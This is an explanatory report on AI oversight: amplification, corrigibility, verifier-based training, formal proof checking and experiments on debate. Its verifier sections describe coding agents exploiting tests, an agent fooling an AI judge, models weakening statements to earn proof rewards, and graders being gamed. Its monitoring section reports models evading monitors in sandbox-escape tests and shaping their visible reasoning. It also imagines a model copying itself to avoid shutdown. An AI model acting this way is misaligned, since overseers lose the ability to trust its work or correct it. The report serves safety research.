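An overseer who reads long documents might encounter a misleading argument or a threat that corrupts their judgement. In a large team of copies, one corrupted member could corrupt others. Christiano proposed limiting how much each overseer sees, so that developers could check in advance that no permitted input would corrupt an overseer.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) called the two options high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to work on a request in ordinary language. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a limited set. Christiano guessed that 10⁸ possible inputs (roughly 10 words of typical English) would probably be safe and 10³⁰ (roughly 38 words) probably wouldn't.

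Wei Dai argued that splitting tasks into such small pieces would lose much of what people know about being helpful. A good translator has a feel for a language that they can't fully put into rules, and they can't use it if they see only a few words at a time. Keeping a user in control may also depend on this kind of judgement, for example to sense when a request is ambiguous. Larger tasks let overseers use their judgement but expose them to manipulation that small tasks protect against.

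Saunders gave an example of splitting a question in a way that looks harmless but isn't corrigible. The question "What action does the user want me to take?" becomes two questions, one about the user's values and one about the best action according to those values. If the first answer is slightly wrong, the second may be to prevent the user from correcting it. Christiano suggested asking instead what the system should do given its best guess about the user's values, which allows the answer to be "ask the user".

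Christiano replied to Dai that the first system could start out poor at understanding people, as long as it avoided harmful optimization and improved as amplification continued. He called Dai's objection reasonable but not decisive, but he couldn't specify such a system, so the objection remains serious. Low-bandwidth oversight also weakens the idea of a human check. Saunders pointed out that developers could record a person's response to every permitted input and replace the person with a lookup table. A person would have made every decision in the table, but couldn't react to anything new.

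### Whether training starts inside the basin

Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* notes that the original conception of corrigibility had no basin of attraction around corrigibility itself. A corrigible system would let engineers keep improving its other properties, but nothing would restore its corrigibility if that was faulty. Christiano's version also needs the system to help repair faults in its own corrigibility.

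Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there might be a good basin, a range of starting points from which models' behaviour improves as they help supervise their own training. But models might start outside it, or the training method might lead to bad behaviour wherever they start. Nobody knows which is true. Irving thought developers had no chance of specifying a superintelligent system's goals precisely, so their best hope was that approximately right goals would be good enough.

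Irving was also wary of assuming that good behaviour would carry over to new tasks. Around 2022, he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. He suggested studying the problem in a small model by saving perhaps 1,000 versions from different training paths, to find where the paths split towards good or bad outcomes.

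The researcher Max Harms has proposed training models with corrigibility as their only goal, so that no other goal gives them a reason to resist correction. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, no benchmarks, training runs or papers had tested this idea in practice.

### Written rules and readable reasoning

Some companies now include corrigibility in the rules they write for their models. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

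Irving said that OpenAI uses more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people, while Anthropic has only a few fixed rules and puts more weight on explaining good behaviour and getting the model to understand it.

Rules like these can train a model to accept correction, but they don't provide a human check during training. Suppose a model misreads the results of a safety test and reports that a dangerous system is safe. A corrigible model will accept a correction, but somebody has to notice the mistake first. In amplification, a person was supposed to take part in every round and could change what the model learned next. With an AI judge, people may write the rules while a model applies them. When a program computes the rewards, training can continue without anyone approving the answers.

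Reading a model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working on a problem, restores part of this check. A person or a monitoring model can look for signs of deception or a misunderstood request before the model acts. But a monitor sees only what the model writes, while an overseer in amplification shapes the reasoning by choosing the subquestions. Irving doubted that such text always shows how a model reached its answer. He said that people often guess an answer and explain it afterwards, and that models do too.

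*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for the UK AI Security Institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight might change. In December, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. Monitoring actions alone has also become less reliable. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that couldn't see their reasoning. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

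## Automated verifiers in place of human approval

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answers instead of a person. Most developers of reasoning models have adopted this method since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a simple loop:

1. The model writes several answers to each question, including its reasoning.
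2. A program checks each answer and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. Training makes the passing answers more likely.
4. The loop repeats, sometimes hundreds of times with the same questions.

In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It works through the addition and puts 77 in a marked box, and the program compares the boxed number with the stored answer.

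*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2026) gives the arithmetic of GRPO, a common algorithm for the third step. GRPO compares each answer with the others to the same question. Suppose two of eight answers pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a passing answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and a failing one gets about −0.6. Training uses this weight to raise or lower the probability of everything in the answer, including the reasoning. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the question.

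### Where the person stood

RLVR has the same two halves as a round of amplification and distillation, but nobody takes part in either.

| Stage | Amplification (2018) | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Producing better work | A person splits up the question and combines the replies of several copies | The model makes many attempts |
| Deciding what is good | The person's judgement in choosing subquestions and weighing replies | A program |
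| Distillation | The model learns to give the team's answers | The model learns to write answers that pass |

As in best-of-N sampling, the amplification comes from making extra attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 independent attempts, and the verifier selects the successful attempts for training.

In amplification, a person or a model imitating one made new judgements in every round. In RLVR, people judge in advance, when they write the checker or the answer key. A person reading a correct security report might notice that it reveals a customer's password, but a program won't reject the report for this unless its author thought to include a rule against it.

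### What a pass guarantees

The programs and models that developers use as verifiers differ greatly in what a pass establishes. The table puts the strongest guarantee first.

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms | The statement may not mean what people intended |
| Answer matching | The final answer equals the stored one | The reasoning, or the stored answer |
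| Test suite | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Its behaviour on all other inputs |
| Learned verifier | A model trained to check answers accepts this one | Anything that model tends to miss |
| Rubric score | A model finds that the answer meets a list of criteria | The model's verdicts, or whatever the list leaves out |
| The model's own critique | The model finds no fault in its answer | Mistakes that it makes both as author and as critic |

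With answer matching, a model can earn the full reward for a lucky guess. Wen and colleagues proved that GRPO still favours correct reasoning on average, as long as correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Their experiment partly supported this. After 400 training steps, a 32-billion-parameter model got most of its training questions right almost every time. Yet on the median question, only about 70% of the right answers had correct reasoning, according to an AI judge. Further training couldn't correct the remaining faulty reasoning, because every answer to those questions was already earning the full reward.

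Test suites are also weaker because an incorrect program can pass them. In Lambert's example, the tests run a program for Fibonacci numbers (each number is the sum of the two before it) on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A program that stores those three results and returns nonsense for every other input would also pass. Adding tests makes this trick harder, but a test suite can cover only a small share of the possible inputs.

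### A checker far weaker than the prover

Proof checkers come closest to filling the role of the weak judge in the 2018 proposals. In a language such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules. The kernel couldn't find an interesting proof by itself. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that a model's tendency to invent things does no harm here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

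In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own, and produced 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean's kernel can check all of this, which no person could realistically do.

A sound proof checker never rewards a false proof, however clever the prover is. Debate gives that protection only if an honest opponent can find the flaw in a false argument and training reaches a good equilibrium, so the weak-judge property holds more strictly for proof checking than for debate. In the terms of the 2018 theory, proof checking corresponds to the class NP.

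A proof checker has limited capabilities but may need a lot of computing power. It must check the whole proof, whereas a debate judge can follow one disputed branch. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, describes an attempt to check the Fermat proof on an ordinary machine, which quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the blogger a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

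According to Willison (2026), in August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main question for at least a decade, with code for the proof checker Lean, at a cost of under $2,000 each. OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. In October it released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena reports that about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

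Models can also write proofs about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. Fuzz tests run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Claude turned the fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries into proofs that cover every input up to a set size. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The work took a few weeks, whereas experts spent years proving that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires.

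These projects used checkers on finished work, but the same checkers can supply rewards in training. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that his new organisation, Resolution, plans to use such rewards in alignment research, because a proof about a theoretical model of AI is "a purely verifiable reward".

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. In this case people would notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

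A translation mistake is more dangerous when it makes the theorem easier to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a test in which a model had to translate a deliberately false claim into a formal statement. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. They warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove.

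Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in model-written software specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing the need for careful specifications, but these figures come from other researchers.

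Long definitions make the problem worse. The AI company Axiom recently announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the blogger hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof worked, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

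Even a faithful formal statement may cover less than the announcement does. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also claims in the papers that infinitely many such examples exist, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

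The software proofs are narrow too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs can't crash, misuse memory or fail a built-in check. A calendar library could return the wrong date and still meet these conditions. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such logic bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect.

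The kernel can also contain bugs. In July 2026, the researcher Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of a flaw in the kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers as saying that they fixed the flaw within an hour of the formal report. According to the Lean release notes (2026), the flaw also got past the tool people use to check possibly dishonest proofs. A second, independent checker didn't have this flaw, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit separate bugs in the kernel and that checker. Such bugs are rare and developers can fix them, but rewarding proofs that exploit them would encourage a model in training to look for them.

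### How small gaps become large rewards

A checker that rarely makes mistakes can still reward mostly wrong answers if the problems are hard. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the checker passes every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker passes all 100 right answers and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the rewarded answers are wrong. If the checker instead rejected 2% of right answers and every wrong one, it would reward 98 answers, all of them right.

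*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared the effects of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. Small models learned to explain the decisions of rules written as programs, so the researchers could compute the right decision and the right reason exactly. They then trained models with seven deliberately faulty verifiers. In a comparison of four verifiers, the damage grew 2.3 times as steeply with wrongly accepted answers as with wrongly rejected ones. The experiments used models with four billion parameters and a single training method, so the ratio may differ for other models or methods.

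Ordinary programming mistakes are enough to create such gaps. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) put realistic bugs into verifiers for mathematics, code and tool calls (structured commands that a model sends to other software). Simple search and learning algorithms then found answers that scored highly but were mostly wrong. The paper recommends fuzzing verifiers before training to find wrong answers that they accept.

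*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding by Zhong and colleagues that coding agents often exploit software tests when given an impossible task. Impossible tasks are a good way to measure cheating because no honest solution can pass. Lambert's claim that models are robust to over-optimisation when training on mathematics and code is therefore too optimistic for software tests.

Verifiers that include a model have more gaps. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, trained an agent with rewards from its verifier, which included an AI judge. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its final message with increasingly complicated code, which led the judge to pass wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the message stopped this.

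Rubrics divide quality into separate criteria, but a model still decides whether an answer meets each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two such graders on medical and science questions, using the majority verdict of a panel of other AI judges as the reference. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 92% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, its scores rose sharply during training, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. The stronger grader reduced the problem, but throughout training it still newly marked criteria as met when the whole panel considered them unmet. Developers often choose weaker graders because they are cheaper.

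### From checkable tasks to self-critique

Many tasks, such as planning a research project, have no automated checker. Irving expects companies to extend training towards these tasks gradually, over repeated rounds. They start with tasks a program can check, and the resulting models are also fairly good at tasks that are slightly harder to check. The companies then see what people use the models for, buy or generate data for the tasks the models did badly, and train again.

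His belief, mentioned earlier, is that they fill the gap with models' critiques of their own work, though he hasn't seen this practice himself.

Published reports support part of it. As described earlier, StepFun trained against a judge built from its own model, and the Indic team combined rewards from an AI judge with rewards from a program. Lambert notes that reasoning models still get a large amount of training on human feedback alongside RLVR. There is less evidence about OpenAI. Interconnects' *RL backlog* speculated that its Deep Research agent might have earned rewards when a model judged a retrieved document to be relevant. So some developers train against models' judgments, including those of models closely related to the one being trained. The reports don't establish how much the leading American companies rely on this.

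Self-critique gives the weakest guarantee of the six verifiers because the misconception that led a model to a wrong answer can also lead it to approve that answer. A model can learn during training to fool even a larger, separate judge, as Wang's experiments with frozen judges showed.

### Approving the specification instead of the work

One view is that verifiers make human approval unnecessary. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in a 2021 essay, reprinted by Interconnects, that if an AI system can't tell whether it is working correctly, people have to check and correct it, so it can never grow beyond what they can monitor and understand. Kleppmann applied similar reasoning to software and would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out the same bottleneck in mathematics, where no researcher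 can personally verify every result.

The opposing view is that people still have to approve the specification. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that proofs need no outside review, but that the definitions, the model of the system and the proof checker all do. Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to say which properties have been verified. Tolmach and Klaus give an example of what can happen without human review. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. The result passed every check, but it was a near copy of the specification in the paper that introduced Etcd's underlying algorithm and had little to do with Etcd itself.

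The evidence favours this second view, though moving approval to the specification saves a lot of work. In Axiom's proof, the file with the theorem's statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but only about 2% of them contain the definitions that people need to check. One approved specification can also be reused for any number of training attempts. The saving is smaller where the specification is nearly as hard to write as the answer. Nobody knows how to state formally what would make the survey of school meals a wise use of three years, so a proof checker cannot verify that it is one.

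Approving a specification is also different from approving what a model does. It happens before training, so it can't be a response to a strategy that appears later.

Corrigibility is especially hard to capture in a specification. Suppose two models submit the same correct proof, but one would accept being shut down and the other would first try to copy itself to another computer. The checker gives both the same reward because it tests only the proof. Developers could write a program that simulates a shutdown order and rewards the model for stopping, but the program could not record why the model stopped. A model that recognises the simulation could stop there and resist elsewhere.

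## Tests of debate as an aid to weak judges

On tasks that no program can check, somebody has to judge the answers. To test whether debate helps, several research groups have shown judges arguments from people or from ordinary, already trained models and counted the correct verdicts. These tests don't train the debaters, so they can't show that debate makes a model honest. They test an earlier step in the safety argument, the claim that a weak judge decides better after a debate than without one.

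Most tests of debate compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for an answer. Consultancy stands in for ordinary human feedback, where a person rates a persuasive answer without hearing the case against it.

### Larger gains when the judge can't see the text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison, and Julian Michael described the experiment in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The questions were about short stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The human debaters, including half of New York University's debate team, could show the judge verified quotations. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so guessing would have scored 50% in either format. Judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than with a consultant, and their confidence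 better predicted whether they were right.

Akbir Khan and colleagues got a similar result in 2024 with language models as debaters. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Michael cautioned that the AI judge in that experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy easy to beat.

When the judge can't read the source text, an opponent can help by quoting evidence that a consultant leaves out. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak. A consultant arguing that he didn't can quote his cheerful speech to the passengers and omit the engineer's note on the captain's desk. The judge can't ask about a note they have never heard of, but an opponent can quote it, and the judge needs little skill to see what it means. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive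 Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in the original consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, judges did better with debate than alone when the text was hidden from them. The results were mixed on tasks where the judge saw everything, so an opponent had no missing text to supply. Of the three kinds of weakness, debate therefore most clearly helped with a lack of information.

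Assigned sides also complicate these comparisons. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who couldn't program judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. The researchers dropped the project mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers to easy questions. When a model argues badly for the wrong answer, the judge's task becomes too easy. But assigning sides can also make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, because a consultant may have to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen.

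### Five pairs of models on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues removed both the hidden text and the assigned sides. In their experiments, a proposer wrote a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle. A critic, the same model in a different role, decided whether to agree with the solution. Both then made their case, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution alone. In both versions, the judge saw the whole problem and the solution, and hidden tests or stored answers showed whether its verdict was right.

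The results are in macro-F1, a score that penalizes a judge for favouring one verdict. For correct solutions, the F1 score is

2a / (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, b the number of wrong ones it accepts, and c the number of correct ones it rejects. The same formula, with the roles reversed, gives a score for wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60 out of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts everything. Its accuracy is 60%, but its F1 scores are 0.75 and zero, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375. A judge who is right about 48 of the 60 correct solutions and 32 of the 40 wrong ones has a macro-F1 of about 0.79.

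| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems solved alone, debater and judge | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
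| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

A point here is 0.01 of macro-F1. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, so Elasky and colleagues reported an overall range of 7 to 16 points. They couldn't rule out gains of up to about three to five points for the last two pairs.

Macro-F1 is also biased, in favour of balanced guessing. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who guesses "correct" at random half the time scores higher than one who does so nine times out of ten. But more balanced guessing doesn't explain the gains here. A judge that had only become more inclined to reject solutions would have rejected more correct ones as well as more wrong ones. In the three successful pairs, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct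 solutions it rejected stayed about the same.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues concluded that the critic must offer a "usable advantage", which has two conditions. The first is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the solution alone. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the GPT-OSS pair and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pair.

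Whether debate worked depended on the critic's lead over the judge. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, solving 60–74% of the problems but correctly assessing 76–91% of the solutions. Because this was also true of the two pairs in which debate failed, it does not show that a model will make a useful critic.

The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's objections itself. If a critic says that a program fails when the input is an empty list, the judge has to work through the program with an empty list, not just note that the critic found a problem and the proposer denied it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking.

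| Judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

The critic's presence made the last two judges do less of their own work. GPT-OSS-20B, at least, was capable of that work, since it usually checked when it had no critic.

With only five pairs, the study can't separate the two conditions, because both held in the same three pairs and failed in the other two. It also can't fully separate them from general ability, since the successful pairs were the most capable. Still, a developer can measure both conditions without a large experiment before using debate to label answers.

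In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after hearing the critic was within three points of the critic's own, so the judge had in effect acquired the critic's ability to spot mistakes. This is useful if the critic is honest, but a judge that follows its critic so closely might also follow a dishonest one. The experiment couldn't test this because, unlike in safety debate, the critic was free to agree with the proposer and had no reward for winning.

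A critic who is allowed to agree with the proposer can also approve a mistake they share. In a pilot on competition mathematics, the proposer misread a problem about handing out sweets to 25 students and answered 300. The critic checked the arithmetic, found it correct and endorsed the answer. An opponent who could win only by finding a flaw would have had more reason to question how the proposer had read the problem.

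### One critique was enough

Elasky and colleagues also cut the debates to the solution and the critic's first response. The judge's scores didn't measurably change. In the successful pairs, verdicts with and without the later speeches agreed 94–99% of the time. A developer who wants one label per answer could therefore ask for one critique and skip the rebuttals.

This result may not apply to weaker judges. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning step by step and held its reply to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, letting the proposer answer the critic kept the verdicts more reliable, although it had made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise limited their conclusion to verdicts at the time of use, because speeches that don't change a verdict might still be useful in training.

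The benefit of a critic didn't come just from extra computation. On code, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant that solved the problem independently and defended its own answer. Macro-F1 rose by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller pair. A second consultant gives the judge another argument to assess but doesn't point out what is wrong with the first.

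### How much the baseline matters

Part of the large gain for the first Qwen pair came from a poor consultancy score. Elasky and colleagues kept the same debates but replaced the judge with a copy of the debaters' model, and separately gave each judge simpler instructions.

| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
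| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scores hardly changed with the larger judge. The larger judge with a consultant nearly matched the smaller judge with debate, so most of the gain from debate disappeared once the judge was strong. The first condition predicts this, and the result is encouraging for the weak-judge property because a weak judge with a critic did about as well as a strong one.

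The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. In response, the smaller judge sometimes invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and overruled correct solutions that both debaters had endorsed. Simpler instructions helped this judge but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's scores, partly because that model more often returned verdicts in an unusable format.

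Faulty answer keys can distort the results too. In earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the programs labelled wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. But many of the tests were wrong. One task asked for all the dates from a start date to an end date, including both. For 1 to 10 January, the test required nine dates instead of ten, so it failed correct programs. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, and Elasky and colleagues left BigCodeBench out of their main results.

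Even the favourable results come from competition problems and puzzles with clear answers. Researchers who tested debate in November 2026 as a way to check research code found little or no benefit.

### People and AI models with mistaken beliefs

People who supervise AI will often have a strong opinion before a debate begins, unlike the judges in the original experiments by Michael and colleagues. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, warns that the resulting bias can lead evaluators into systematic errors.

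Carro and colleagues therefore chose judges so that about half began with a false belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. For example, somebody who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to accept a false statement that US policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The judges picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. A total of 507 people took part across five experiments, and each person saw only one topic.

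In the main debate experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although the judges became more confident. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but the group had started unusually low, and its average would have moved towards 50% if everyone had ignored the debate and guessed again. A more cautious comparison is between the two final scores, which differ by about nine percentage points. With roughly a hundred people in each experiment, chance alone could produce that difference.

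Other results make it more plausible that the effect is real. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave confident judges more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After a debate, judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgments. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement. An earlier paper, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), also found that debate helped judges with contested claims, though the gains for people were smaller.

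AI judges did less well. The table shows their accuracy before and after a debate. For the last column, Carro and colleagues told the judge to adopt a general belief about the topic, which was true in half the cases and false in the rest.

| Judge | With no assigned belief | With an assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
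| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Three small open models became less accurate after a debate when they had no assigned belief. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Without an assigned belief, the leading models could already answer most questions correctly, so a debate could add little and could lead them to abandon a right answer. Judges with an assigned belief were playing a role, with instructions to answer from that viewpoint but to change their answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to a false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognize the better argument. The study therefore shows that these AI judges are a poor substitute for people in this task, but not that debate works for people and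 fails for weaker models in general.

Panels made up of copies of one AI model had the same weakness as cooperative debate. In discussions among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

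### Wider gaps between judge and debaters

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the outcome changes as models become more capable. In its debate game, two models argued about questions from a test of truthfulness. More capable judges did better, while the debaters' success stayed flat because each faced an equally capable opponent. The study's three other games involved social deception, hidden flaws in code and wargaming. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the results, the overseer succeeded most often in debate when the gap in ability was held fixed. But in every game, oversight worked less often as the overseen system became stronger.

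In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. But in the same experiments, debate could reduce accuracy on tasks without hidden information if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate, because the debaters have little to add if there is almost no gap and the judge can't follow them if it is very large. The people in their own study benefited even though Claude Opus 4.5 knew far more about the topics, which doesn't fit this pattern neatly.

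The 2018 theory requires debaters to narrow a dispute until it reaches a step the judge can check, but in all of these experiments they simply make speeches. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this looser kind of debate, which had already proved unreliable with human debaters in 2019. A failure of free-form debate is weaker evidence against protocols that do narrow the dispute.

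In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow disputes by having models cooperate instead of compete. Two models that begin with different answers look for the premise or step that causes their disagreement. Each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's, and a weaker judge reads the exchange. On three sets of expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

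Their theory suggests where the gain comes from. If the judge accepts any answer that both models agree on, its accuracy is roughly

T + qD

where T is the share of questions on which the models agree on the truth, D is the share on which they still disagree, and q is the judge's chance of picking the right side of a disagreement. In a standard debate the models never agree, so accuracy is simply q, or 50% for a judge who can only guess. Suppose that, working together, the models agree on the truth 45% of the time, agree on a mistake 20% of the time and otherwise remain divided. The same guessing judge is now right 62.5% of the time.

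The judge in this example benefits because the models reach the truth more often than they settle on a shared mistake, not because it has become better at judging. How often they reach the truth depends on their ability and honesty. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat either method. But only safety debate gives the models opposed rewards to guard against a shared lie.

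## Training debaters against a weak judge

Debate could help a judge when the debaters are ordinary models and still fail as a training method, because rewarding a model for winning teaches it to exploit the judge's mistakes. A few teams have trained debaters to test this. Their experiments come closest to the 2018 proposal because the debaters have opposing rewards, which are used to update the model's weights.

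### Early training with hidden stories

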